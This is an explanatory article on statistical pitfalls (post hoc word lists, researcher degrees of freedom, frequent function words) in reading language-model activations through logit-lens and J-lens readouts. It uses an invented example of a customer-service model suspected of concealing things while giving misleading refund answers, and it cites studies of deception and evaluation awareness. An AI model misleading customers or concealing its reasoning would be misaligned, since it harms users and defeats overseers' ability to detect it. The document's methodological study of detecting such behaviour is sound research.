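# How word lists chosen after the hypothesis inflate the evidence for it in interpretability research

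## Reading a model's internal states as lists of words

Interpretability research studies how the numbers that an AI model computes between its input and its output relate to what it does. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often turn those numbers into lists of words. Many then count the words that fall into a category such as "deception" or "evaluation" and offer the count as evidence about the model. The strength of this evidence depends a good deal on how and when they chose the category.

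In an invented example, a researcher is studying a customer-service model that sometimes gives misleading answers about refunds. She looks at the word lists for the moments just before a misleading answer and notices "fake" in a few places and "but" in many. She suspects that the model is concealing something. She then chooses twelve "concealment words", including "fake", "hidden", "secret" and "but", and counts how often they appear in the word lists from the same conversations. They appear more often before misleading answers than before honest ones. To judge whether she has found anything, readers need to know where the word lists came from and how many decisions she made before arriving at this result.

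### Tokens, layers and internal states

A language model works on tokens rather than directly on words. Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary, and each is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Variants of the same word count separately, so "Evaluation", "evaluation" and " evaluation" with a space in front are three different tokens.

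The model turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at every position, partly by drawing on earlier positions. The internal state that researchers want to read is the vector at one position after one layer, which papers call an activation of the "residual stream". After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. It then converts these scores into the probability that each token comes next.

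### The logit lens and the J-lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, asked what happens if one applies that last step too early, to a state from the middle of the stack. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and one position, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one and keeps their order. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives the readout, a ranked list for one layer and one position.

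In GPT-2 the results often made sense, though very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. For a text that broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the states probably hold information that no ranking of tokens shows.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the assumption gets worse the earlier the layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They nudge an internal state very slightly and measure how the final vectors change, at the same position and at every later one. A Jacobian is the table that records these changes, one entry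 for each pair of input number and output number. They average it over many positions and a thousand ordinary texts, and put the average in front of the usual last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, the rate at which the final vector at position $t'$ changes with the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average is needed because a Jacobian from a single text mixes what a state generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses that state in that text. Even building the lens takes some judgement. For their main model, Gurnee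 and colleagues measured the effect on the next-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran both lenses on a small Google model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown gave "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and led the list for the next three layers, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

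Both methods always produce a list of top ten tokens, even where the model's internal state has nothing to do with any word. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that in the J-lens, each token has its own direction at each layer, and its rank depends on the inner product of that direction with the internal state, a measure of how far the two point the same way. Every token therefore gets a score for every internal state.

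### From readouts to a number

To get from readouts to a claim about concealment, the researcher has to make at least seven decisions.

1. She picks the words. Some lists are long and some are tiny. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and variants, with Chinese terms added, while Gurnee and colleagues built one score for awareness of being tested from "fictional" and "simulation" alone.
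2. She decides which tokens stand for each word: with or without a capital, with or without a leading space, whole words only or fragments such as "fak" as well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has separate lists with one, two and three spellings of "evaluation", next to a much longer list of related words.
3. She sets the cut-off $k$, the number of top tokens that she will look at in each readout. Five, ten and 25 all occur in the J-lens paper.
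4. She chooses the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts of roughly the first third of a model noisy, and those of the last few layers taken up with the next token, so they mostly used the band between. They concede that their judgement of where the band ends was "somewhat post-hoc".
5. She chooses the positions in the text: all of them, the last one before the answer, or a few that seem important. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses three, among them the end of the customer's question and the first token of the answer.
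6. She chooses how to score. She can count tokens, or add up the probability that the lens gives to the listed words. She can also subtract the score of some unrelated words, as Gurnee and colleagues did with a hundred of them.
7. She chooses what to compare the result with, such as honest answers, another model, or the same model before some stage of its training.

If she counts, a hit is a token in a readout that belongs to her word list, and her total is

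$$H = \sum_{\ell \in L}\ \sum_{t \in T} \big|\,\text{top}_k(\ell,t) \cap S\,\big|$$

where $S$ is the word list in token form, $L$ the chosen layers, $T$ the chosen positions, and $\text{top}_k(\ell,t)$ the first $k$ tokens of the readout at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The bars stand for "the number of tokens in". The version with probabilities runs over the same layers and positions, and adds up the lens probability of every token in $S$ whether or not it reached the top $k$.

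Suppose she takes the top ten tokens at each of 50 positions in ten layers. Each conversation has 10 × 50 × 10 = 5,000 places where a hit could occur. If she finds an average of 150 hits in misleading conversations and 90 in honest ones, the hit rates are 3 per cent and 1.8 per cent.

The 150 means little without the base rate, which is how often hits occur when the hypothesis is false. She uses the honest conversations to estimate it, and that works only if they resemble the misleading ones in every other way that affects the words. If the misleading answers were mostly about refund disputes and the honest ones about opening hours, "but" and "fake" could differ between the two groups even without any concealment.

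The base rate also depends on the kind of word. "Fake" is a content word, which names a thing, an action or a quality, like "fraud" or "exam". "But" is a function word, a very common grammatical word like "the", "not" or "I" that fits into nearly any sentence on any subject. Her total treats a hit on "fake" and a hit on "but" as equal evidence. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, raises the possibility that top-$k$ lists also favour tokens that are more likely in general.

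The 150 hits are not independent observations. Each layer only adds an update to the state below it, so a "fake" that ranks high at one layer will often rank high at neighbouring layers, and one sighting can be counted eight or ten times. The total also depends on the settings. With three cut-offs, four bands of layers and three sets of positions to choose from, counting hits gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 possible scores from the same readouts. Adding up probabilities, which needs no cut-off, gives another 4 × 3 = 12. That makes 48 possible scores before she changes any words on the list.

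### Why it is easy to see something in a readout

Reading a 200-token text at 25 layers yields 5,000 readouts, with 50,000 entries in their top tens alone. Nobody reads all of these with equal care. People skim until a word stands out, and "fake" stands out more than "table". Many entries are also unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues report that they could make no sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and that they haven't systematically studied how often this happens. They don't know whether these readouts are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. Someone who skips the puzzling lists and stops at the striking ones has already made a selection, probably without noticing.

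The words that stand out are often ambiguous. A lens outputs single tokens, and Gong and colleagues point out that "black" could belong to "black hole" or "black coffee". "Fictional" may reflect a suspicion that the situation is staged, but Gurnee and colleagues note that it could also come up in an ordinary conversation about novels. The longer lists in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* include "test" and "score" as signs of evaluation, and "real", "live" and "help" as signs of real use. All five also have everyday meanings unrelated to evaluation or real use.

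A single concept can also appear as many different tokens, including synonyms, word fragments and foreign equivalents. When Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readouts to an automated investigator, a language model that checks claims about another model, they sensibly instructed it to treat each readout as a bag of ideas and to look for a family of related words instead of one exact term. But there is no fixed rule for which words belong to a family. "Hidden" clearly belongs with concealment, "private" may belong, and "but" belongs only if one imagines the model having second thoughts. Anyone who decides which words count while looking at the readouts will find it hard not to choose words that appear in them.

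This does little harm in the spider example. As *J-Space* remarks, a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also used known answers when they compared the lenses. They assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out an intermediate idea found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For each prompt, they fixed the right word and one position beforehand, then checked how high each lens ranked that word. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets, though only modestly on two. This is good evidence that the J-lens can find a word that ought to be there. It doesn't show that a striking word means what a reader takes it to mean, and when someone suspects a model of concealment, there is no known answer to check that reading against.

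### Generating a hypothesis and testing one

Readouts can still be useful for finding ideas. Nanda, who replicated the paper's core claims on another model, expects the J-lens to be useful in practice largely for generating hypotheses. He also expects many false positives, some from errors of the method and some from people misreading it. A false lead does little harm if somebody checks it afterwards. According to the interpretability site Neuronpedia (2026), demonstrations of the J-lens are online for 12 models, so almost anyone can now look for leads.

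A hypothesis drawn from a readout needs to be tested with evidence that the readout did not supply. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might implant a thought in its internal states and would ask it to report what it noticed. When they began its answer with a claim to have detected such a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". They then found "elephant" near the top of a readout at a comma in their own prompt, which suggested that the model draws its answer partly from states at those earlier positions. To test this, they added the J-lens direction for a different word, such as "lightning", to the states at the user's turn and ran the model again, rather than searching more readouts for elephants and other animals. Across a hundred such words, the model reported the added one in most trials. They had chosen each word before the model answered, so the prediction could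 have failed.

The researcher with the refund conversations has done only the first half of this. She got her hypothesis from seeing "fake" and "but", which is a fair use of a readout. But she then counted those words in the same conversations, so the hits she reports as support include every one that first made her suspicious.

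## How choosing the word list after seeing the results manufactures support

The refund researcher's twelve words are a post hoc list, which is a word list that its author wrote or changed after seeing the results it is used to score. A list is post hoc only in relation to particular results, so the same twelve words would not be post hoc if she applied them unchanged to next month's conversations. A list of forty words that she wrote in January becomes post hoc in March if she deletes even three of them after looking at the counts.

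### Eighteen hits to none, with no effect at all

Suppose that the model conceals nothing, and that the words in its readouts have no connection with whether an answer is misleading. The researcher has 200 candidate words that she would accept as signs of concealment. She also has two equally large batches of readouts, one from misleading conversations (the target) and one from honest ones (the control). Each word turns up somewhere in the target with probability 0.1 and, independently, somewhere in the control with probability 0.1. On average, the 200 words divide like this:

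| | Absent from control | Present in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in target** | 18 | 2 |
| **Absent from target** | 162 | 18 |

If she counts each word once per batch, the 200 words score 20 in the target and 20 in the control, which is correct when there is no effect. But she wants words that distinguish misleading conversations from honest ones, so she keeps only those that appear in the target and not in the control. She can expect 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 of them. When she scores the same readouts with these words, she gets 18 in the target and 0 in the control.

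The sign test is a standard way to judge such a score. It treats each word that appears on only one side as a coin toss and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided. For 18 heads in 18 tosses, that probability is 0.5^18, or about 0.000004. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

The coin was not fair, though. Her list excluded any word that appeared only in the control, so every word on it was certain to come up heads. The length of the list varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about four words, but any list of five or more passes the 5 per cent test, and she would get fewer than five only about once in 20,000 attempts. Her way of building the list therefore raises the test's false alarm rate from 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

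The advantage disappears with fresh data, meaning results that played no part in forming the hypothesis or the list. Each of the 18 words again has a 0.1 chance of appearing on either side, so the expected score is 1.8 for both.

The same procedure also exaggerates real effects. Suppose concealment does raise each word's chance of appearing in the target, from 0.1 to 0.15. The researcher now keeps 200 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 27 words and scores 27 to 0. On fresh data, the same words would average about 4 to 2.7. The post hoc score therefore gives very little information about how strong the effect is, and it looks much like the score she got when there was no effect.

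### Trying several lists

Few people would choose words by so blunt a rule. In a milder version, the researcher writes 20 complete lists without looking at the readouts, tests each one properly at the 5 per cent level, and reports the one that works best. If there is no effect and the lists are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the lists were independent, fourteen would be enough for a better than even chance of a false alarm. In practice the chance would be lower, because lists on the same theme share words and she scores them all on the same readouts. Her choices of cut-off, layers and positions allowed 48 possible scores, which would give a 91 per cent chance of a false alarm if they were independent. Many of them overlap heavily, so the real figure must be lower, by an amount that depends on the overlap.

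Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the effect of this kind of freedom in psychology experiments. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect and analysed each as a flexible researcher might. Choosing between two related outcome measures and their average raised the rate of false positives from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Adding ten participants per group if the first result fell short raised it to 7.7 per cent, bringing in the participants' gender to 11.7, and having the option to drop one of three experimental conditions to 12.6. A researcher who used all four freedoms would get a significant result from noise 61 per cent of the time.

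They also did it in an experiment with real people. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out, by their dates of birth, to be nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another tune, with a p-value of 0.04. The data were genuine, but the team had also played some students a third song and left them out, checked the results after roughly every ten participants, and collected a dozen or so other measures, including each father's age. They reported only the analysis that adjusted for father's age, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

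Choosing a word list gives a researcher more freedom than the psychologists had. They had a dozen or so measures to choose from, whereas someone with 200 candidate words can include or exclude each one.

### How far the result should move an opinion

The loss of evidence can also be put in terms of belief. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by this ratio:

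$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{false})}$$

For example, a word list that the researcher fixed before seeing the results might have a 0.6 chance of scoring clearly higher in the misleading conversations if the model is concealing something, and a 0.05 chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 12 to 4, or 75 per cent, if the list does score clearly higher.

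If she instead chooses the words after seeing the results, she can report only that she found a list of concealment words that fits. If the model conceals something, she would find such a list with probability 0.98. If it doesn't, she would still find one with probability 0.90, because there are plenty of words to choose from. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09, so her reader should raise the probability of concealment from 20 per cent to about 21.

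A limited search falls between these two cases. If she reports a success whenever at least one of five independent lists succeeds, the ratio drops from 12 to 4.4 and the reader ends up 52 per cent confident in the hypothesis. With 20 lists, the ratio is 1.6 and the reader's confidence is 28 per cent.

The free search raised the chance of success when the hypothesis is true from 0.6 to 0.98. This can feel like an improvement to the person making the list, since a list she adjusts to the readouts hardly ever misses a real effect. But such a list also almost always appears to find an effect when there is none, and she doesn't see this because she has only one set of results.

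These figures apply when the reader knows only that some list fitted. A reader who can inspect the words and all the readouts has more evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the timing of the choice matters in itself.

### How it happens without bad faith

Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity combined with the desire for a result, which doesn't require malice. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers who discarded implausibly fast responses had set the cutoff at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or had used some other rule. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so researchers can defend whichever one gives the result they want. Decisions about which words to put on a list are at least as easy to defend.

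Suppose the refund researcher does begin properly, with twelve words she wrote down before looking. If there is no effect and the probabilities are still 0.1, she can expect a score of 1.2 to 1.2.

She reads through the target readouts and notices "masked" and "disguise", which she feels she should have thought of. If 60 more words would strike her this way, six of them will be in the target, and she adds those six. About 0.6 of those six will also be in the control, so the score is now 7.2 to 1.8. She never notices the other synonyms, including the five or so that appear only in the control.

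Next she checks the hits in the honest conversations. One is "private", in a conversation about private customer data, which has nothing to do with concealment, so she removes the word. If she finds a similar reason to remove each of the original words that appeared only in the honest conversations, about one on average, the score becomes 7.2 to 0.7. She may also remove the words that appeared nowhere. This doesn't change the score, but every word left on the list now occurs in the misleading conversations, which makes the list look very well chosen.

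Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe the same step in a study by Petersen and colleagues, which linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers expected the link to depend on the men's social and economic status. In the American sample, this dependence was not significant with the full questionnaire, but it became significant after they removed two questions that fitted poorly with the others and might have sounded odd to Americans. Their reason for removing the questions may well be sound, but they made the decision when they already had the data.

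The researcher can also widen the theme from "concealment" to "concealment or unease", which lets in "careful", "wrong" and "worry". If the wider theme brings in another 100 candidates and she again adds those she sees in the target, the expected score rises to 17.2 against 1.7. The ratio is still about ten to one, but the larger counts will make the result of any significance test look more impressive.

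Finally, some words are ambiguous. "Cover" might refer to a cover story or to insurance cover, and she has to decide each time whether it counts. If ten doubtful cases turn up on each side and she favors the hypothesis in seven of each ten, she counts seven in the target as concealment but only three in the control. This adds seven to the target's count and three to the control's, even though the word list hasn't changed.

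### HARKing, degrees of freedom, forking paths and the Texas sharpshooter

Four terms from the research methods literature describe problems of this kind. They refer to different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known", as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, lists six surveys of psychologists and management researchers in which between 27 and 58 per cent, with an average of 43 per cent, admitted to having done something of this sort at least once. How common it is in interpretability research is unknown.

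Researcher degrees of freedom, a term from Simmons and colleagues, are the decisions that a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, what to exclude, and which measures to combine. A researcher may or may not take advantage of them. The choice of word list is one, and the refund researcher had several others, including the cut-off and the choice of comparison.

The garden of forking paths is what Gelman and Loken call a single analysis whose details depend on the data. They contrast it with an analysis that someone fixed in advance, and with "fishing", where a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best. If $y$ stands for the readouts, $S$ for the word list and $H$ for the score, their distinction looks like this:

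- List fixed in advance: $H(y, S)$
- Forking paths: $H(y, S(y))$, one list, which would have been different had the readouts been different
- Fishing: $H(y, S_{\text{best}}(y))$, the best score from many lists

Choosing the word list after seeing the results invalidates the p-value, even for the many researchers accused of fishing who truthfully say they ran only one test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. If "private" and "sealed" had stood out instead of "fake", the refund researcher would have counted those.

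Their best-known example is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy insisted that they had set out to test this one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the two-word category "red or pink" could have had one word or three, because a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have suited the theory, and even white and grey could have been explained as bland colours that bring out the pink of a face. Beall and Tracy could also have chosen different days. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all the others, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

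With word lists, there is little difference between forking and fishing. A researcher who goes through 200 words one at a time and keeps those that appear only in the target has made one list and run one test, but no other selection from those words could have given her a larger lead. Her result is the same as if she had tried all $2^{200}$ possible lists and reported the best one.

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is named after a story about a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. The logician John Venn told a version of it in 1866. In the version that Rubin uses, the man first rubs out the target he missed. The fallacy is taking the match between hole and target as evidence of good aim, a mistake that a reader can make as easily as the person who fired.

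A researcher who makes one word list in light of the readouts has taken a forking path, and one who scores several lists and reports the best is fishing. Both are using a researcher degree of freedom, and anyone who treats the score as support for the hypothesis commits the sharpshooter fallacy. HARKing involves a post hoc hypothesis rather than a post hoc list, and either can occur without the other. Someone who has suspected for years that a model conceals things, and says so, can still build her word list from the readouts. Another researcher might run a ready-made dictionary of emotion words over her data, find more anger than she expected, and write the paper as if she had predicted it, in which case only her hypothesis is post hoc.

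The refund researcher got her hypothesis from the readouts, so she is HARKing if she writes that she "tested the hypothesis that the model conceals information". If she explains where the idea and the words came from, she isn't HARKing. Her 18 to 0 result is still no stronger as evidence, but readers have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

She might reply that a paper should report what is in the data. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this answer, but they add that anyone who gives it must also give up the p-value, since she can no longer claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. She would then have only a description of some readouts, though it may be an interesting one.

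### How much damage it does

Some researchers think the alarm about HARKing is overdone. Murphy and Aguinis (2017), in a simulation study also titled *HARKing*, distinguish "cherry-picking" from "question trolling". Cherry-picking is choosing the most favourable of several measures or samples that address the same question, while question trolling is searching through many different questions for a notable answer. In their simulations, cherry-picking changed estimated effect sizes only slightly. Question trolling inflated them substantially, particularly when the practice was common and there were many results to choose from.

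On this account, swapping one sensible list of concealment words for another should distort the evidence little, while moving from concealment to unease to sarcasm should distort it a lot. Even if that is true of whole lists, it is less reassuring when someone chooses word by word. Murphy and Aguinis expected the distortion to grow with the number of results to choose from and to shrink as samples get larger. The 18-to-0 example has 200 words to choose from and only one observation of each word on each side, so both factors should increase the distortion.

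More data would make the false effect smaller, but it would look just as certain. Suppose she has 100 conversations of each kind, and each word has a 0.1 probability of appearing in any one conversation, whichever kind it is. She keeps the words that appear in more misleading conversations than honest ones. This leaves about 90 of the 200 words, which appear on average in about 12 misleading conversations and 8 honest ones. That difference is fairly small, but a sign test on the 90 words still comes out at 90 to 0.

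They also make it easier to recognise a real effect. The luckiest of the 200 words would typically appear in about 16 misleading conversations and 4 honest ones. If "fake" appeared in 90 and 5, selection could not explain the difference, even though she counted the word only after noticing it. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements. In Rubin's related example of a biased coin, someone who guesses the direction of the bias after 100 tosses is more likely to be right than someone who guesses after three, though both guesses fit the tosses they came from.

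Rubin goes further in a later paper, *The Costs of HARKing*, arguing that Kerr's claims about the costs of the practice are misconceived, misattributed, unsupported by evidence, or fail to account for the protection that peer review and open data provide. He may be right about science in general, where the effect on replication is hard to measure. For a word list, open data does offer some protection, because readers can score other words and see how easily they do just as well, but they need all the readouts to do this, not just the list and the total.

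### Borderline cases

Researchers often draw up the list after a pilot on other prompts, which is sensible. The list is post hoc only for the pilot, so a score from the main study alone is a fair test. The test is no longer fair if the researcher later adds the pilot to the total. If there is no effect and the pilot is as large as the main study, she would expect 18 to 0 from the pilot and 1.8 to 1.8 from the main study, or 19.8 to 1.8 together. Simmons and colleagues mention the freedom to decide afterwards whether early data were a pilot or part of the experiment, but did not include it in their 61 per cent.

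The "other prompts" also have to be different enough from the pilot prompts. If the main prompts are the pilot prompts with the customers' names changed, many of the same words will come up again for reasons unrelated to concealment. Suppose half of the 18 words repeat their earlier behaviour and the other half behave independently of it. The expected score is then 9.9 to 0.9, even with no effect. The same problem arises if she chooses the list from layer 20 and scores it at layer 21 of the same conversations, because neighbouring layers share many of their words. Although she hadn't seen the layer 21 results, she had seen most of what was in them, so the list should count as post hoc there too.

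A researcher may also find a suitable list in an old publication after seeing her results. Rubin compares this to a sharpshooter who misses his target, dusts off the wall around the bullet hole, and uncovers another target that somebody painted years ago. He distinguishes hypothesising *after* the results are known from hypothesising *on the basis of* them, and holds that only the latter prevents a fair test. By that standard the old list is not post hoc. Nor is it post hoc under the definition at the start of this section, since whoever wrote it had not seen her results. However, the number of published lists she could choose from matters. If she had 20 and took the one that fitted, the chance of a false positive is again up to 64 per cent.

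She could also ask a colleague who has seen none of the readouts to list words for concealment. This is better than writing the list herself, but it may not be enough. She chose the theme of concealment because she had seen "fake", and a colleague asked for concealment words will probably think of "fake", so information about the results still reaches the list through the theme. Rubin adopts the philosopher John Worrall's idea that evidence is new for a hypothesis only if nobody used information about it to construct the hypothesis. For word lists, this means "saw results" has to include what an author learned second-hand. The colleague's list is post hoc for the conversations that suggested the theme, at least in the case of "fake" and closely related words.

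The definition also covers some harmless changes. Suppose that after scoring, the researcher finds that she typed "hiden" for "hidden" and corrects it. The list is now post hoc, even if she would have made the same correction whatever the score. But if the score had already been high enough, she might have left the error alone or never looked for it. She may not know whether she would have corrected it anyway, and someone who sees only the corrected list can't know.

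## Why very common function words make the problem worse

The refund researcher's list includes "but" along with "fake", "hidden" and "secret". "But" is so much more common than the other words that it can determine the total on its own. This would be a problem even if she had written all twelve words before seeing any readouts.

### How few words make up most of a text

Word frequencies are very uneven. According to Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, the frequency $f$ of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank $r$, where the most common word has rank 1:

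$$f(r) \propto r^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the hundredth most common word turns up about a hundredth as often as the most common one.

Nearly all of the most common English words are function words. Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* that an English speaker knows well over 100,000 words, and that the fewer than 400 function words among them make up over half of daily speech. In their archive of about 67 million words from essays, blogs, novels, diaries and conversations, the 20 most common words were all function words and made up about 30 per cent of the text. The least common of the 20, "but", made up 0.62 per cent.

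Tokens follow the same pattern. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, counted a billion tokens from a collection of training texts. The 15 most common tokens made up 22.6 per cent of the text, and 122 tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, made up 40 per cent. Those 122 are mostly function words and punctuation marks. Function words are also spread more evenly across documents than content words. "Of" occurs at much the same rate in every document, while "Tokyo" is missing from most and frequent in a few.

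### Counting any hit as a sign

Suppose the researcher looks at 50 slots, a slot being one place in a readout where a hit could occur, and takes a single hit as a sign of concealment. The model conceals nothing, and her content words fill 0.1 per cent of slots by chance. If the slots are independent, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049.$$

She now adds a few function words that fill another 3 per cent of slots:

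$$1 - 0.969^{50} \approx 0.79.$$

Her false alarm rate has risen from about 5 per cent to 79 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent is not extreme, since "I" alone would fill 3.6 per cent of slots if readouts contained words at the same rates as Chung and Pennebaker's archive. Over a conversation with 5,000 slots, her longer list would average 155 hits without any concealment, slightly more than the 150 she found in her misleading conversations.

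The function words also make even a correct alarm nearly worthless as evidence. The next table shows the effect if concealment triples the rate of the content words, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and does not change the rate of the function words.

| List | Any hit, no concealment | Any hit, concealment | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 4.9% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| With function words | 79.3% | 81.3% | 1.03 |

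Someone who gave concealment a 20 per cent chance should raise that to 42 per cent after a hit from the first list, but barely change it after a hit from the second.

These figures change if the 50 slots come from one position at five neighbouring layers, since their readouts overlap. In the extreme case, all five top tens are identical and she has only ten independent slots. The chance of at least one hit then drops to 27 per cent with the function words and 1 per cent without them. The expected number of hits with the function words stays at 1.55, because hits come less often but five at a time. Real readouts lie somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Assuming independence therefore overstates the false alarms if she only checks whether there was a hit. It understates them if she counts hits and treats each as a separate observation, because the variance of the total can be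 up to five times as large as she assumes.

### Dilution with a good control, inflation without one

Now suppose the researcher adds a control by comparing the misleading conversations with honest ones that match them in subject, length and style, so that function words are equally common in both. Suppose also that concealment is real and doubles the rate of the content words. In 50 slots, the expected number of content-word hits rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the expected total, including function words, rises from 1.55 to 1.60.

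More data doesn't remove the difference between the lists. With 100,000 slots per condition, the content words alone score 100 and 200, and the full list scores 3,100 and 3,200. A rough test divides the gap between two counts by its standard error:

$$z \approx \frac{H_1 - H_0}{\sqrt{H_1 + H_0}}$$

Here $H_1$ is the count in the misleading conversations and $H_0$ is the count in the honest ones. A $z$ beyond about 2 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The content words alone give a $z$ of 5.8, while the full list gives 1.3. With a well-matched control, function words therefore weaken the evidence, and a researcher using the full list would miss a clear effect.

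Function words can also inflate the result when their own frequency differs between conditions. If they are 20 per cent more common in the misleading conversations, while the content words score 100 in both, the totals are 3,100 and 3,700, and $z$ is about 7. This meaningless difference produces a stronger result than the real doubling of the content words in the previous example. If every sighting repeats across five layers, correcting for the repetition means dividing $z$ by $\sqrt{5}$, which gives 3.3 and would still pass the test.

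Differences of this size are common. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive, "but" makes up 0.38 per cent of published writing and 0.80 per cent of speech. "I" makes up 1 per cent of published writing and nearly 6 per cent of essays about emotional events. The articles "a", "an" and "the" make up 6.6 per cent of the words in Chung and Pennebaker's own chapter, against 4 per cent in normal speech. A message refusing a refund probably uses "but" and "not" more often than one giving opening hours, whether or not the messages are honest.

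Conversation length also affects the result, especially if a single hit is enough to count a conversation. Suppose the misleading conversations have 100 slots each and the honest ones have 50. With 100 conversations of each kind and no concealment, the content words would produce a hit in about 10 misleading conversations and 5 honest ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. The full list would produce a hit in about 96 and 79, a gap well past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

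Fresh data does not solve this problem. Unlike the chance advantage of a post hoc list, a difference in grammar is real, so it will recur in the same direction and at about the same size. The researcher could fix her list in advance, test it on new conversations, get a $z$ of 7 again, and still be wrong about concealment. If she had also chosen her function words after seeing which ones favoured her hypothesis, picking "but" and "not" over "and" and "of", the new result would seem to confirm her choice.

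Common content words can cause the same problem. In pager messages from September 11, 2001, much of an apparent rise in anger came from one automated alert containing the word "critical".

### Why frequent tokens rise to the top of a readout

Nanda suspected that top-$k$ lists favour tokens that are likely in general, and there are several reasons why they might.

One is a constant built into some models. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales the state and then adds a fixed vector $b$, called a bias. The score of a token $w$ is therefore a sum of two parts:

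$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{s}\right) + u_w \cdot b$$

Here $x$ is the state, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of its entries, $\gamma$ is a fixed set of multipliers ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry), and $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The second part does not depend on the state. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that it closely follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2. Both lenses reuse the final normalisation, so they favour common tokens in this way at every layer and position.

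The constant matters less in larger models. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed it, the distance between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only to 0.17 in the two largest. Many newer models have no such constant. Five of the eight models compared in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) lack it. It is also missing from the J-lens formula that Gong and colleagues give, where the final step only rescales.

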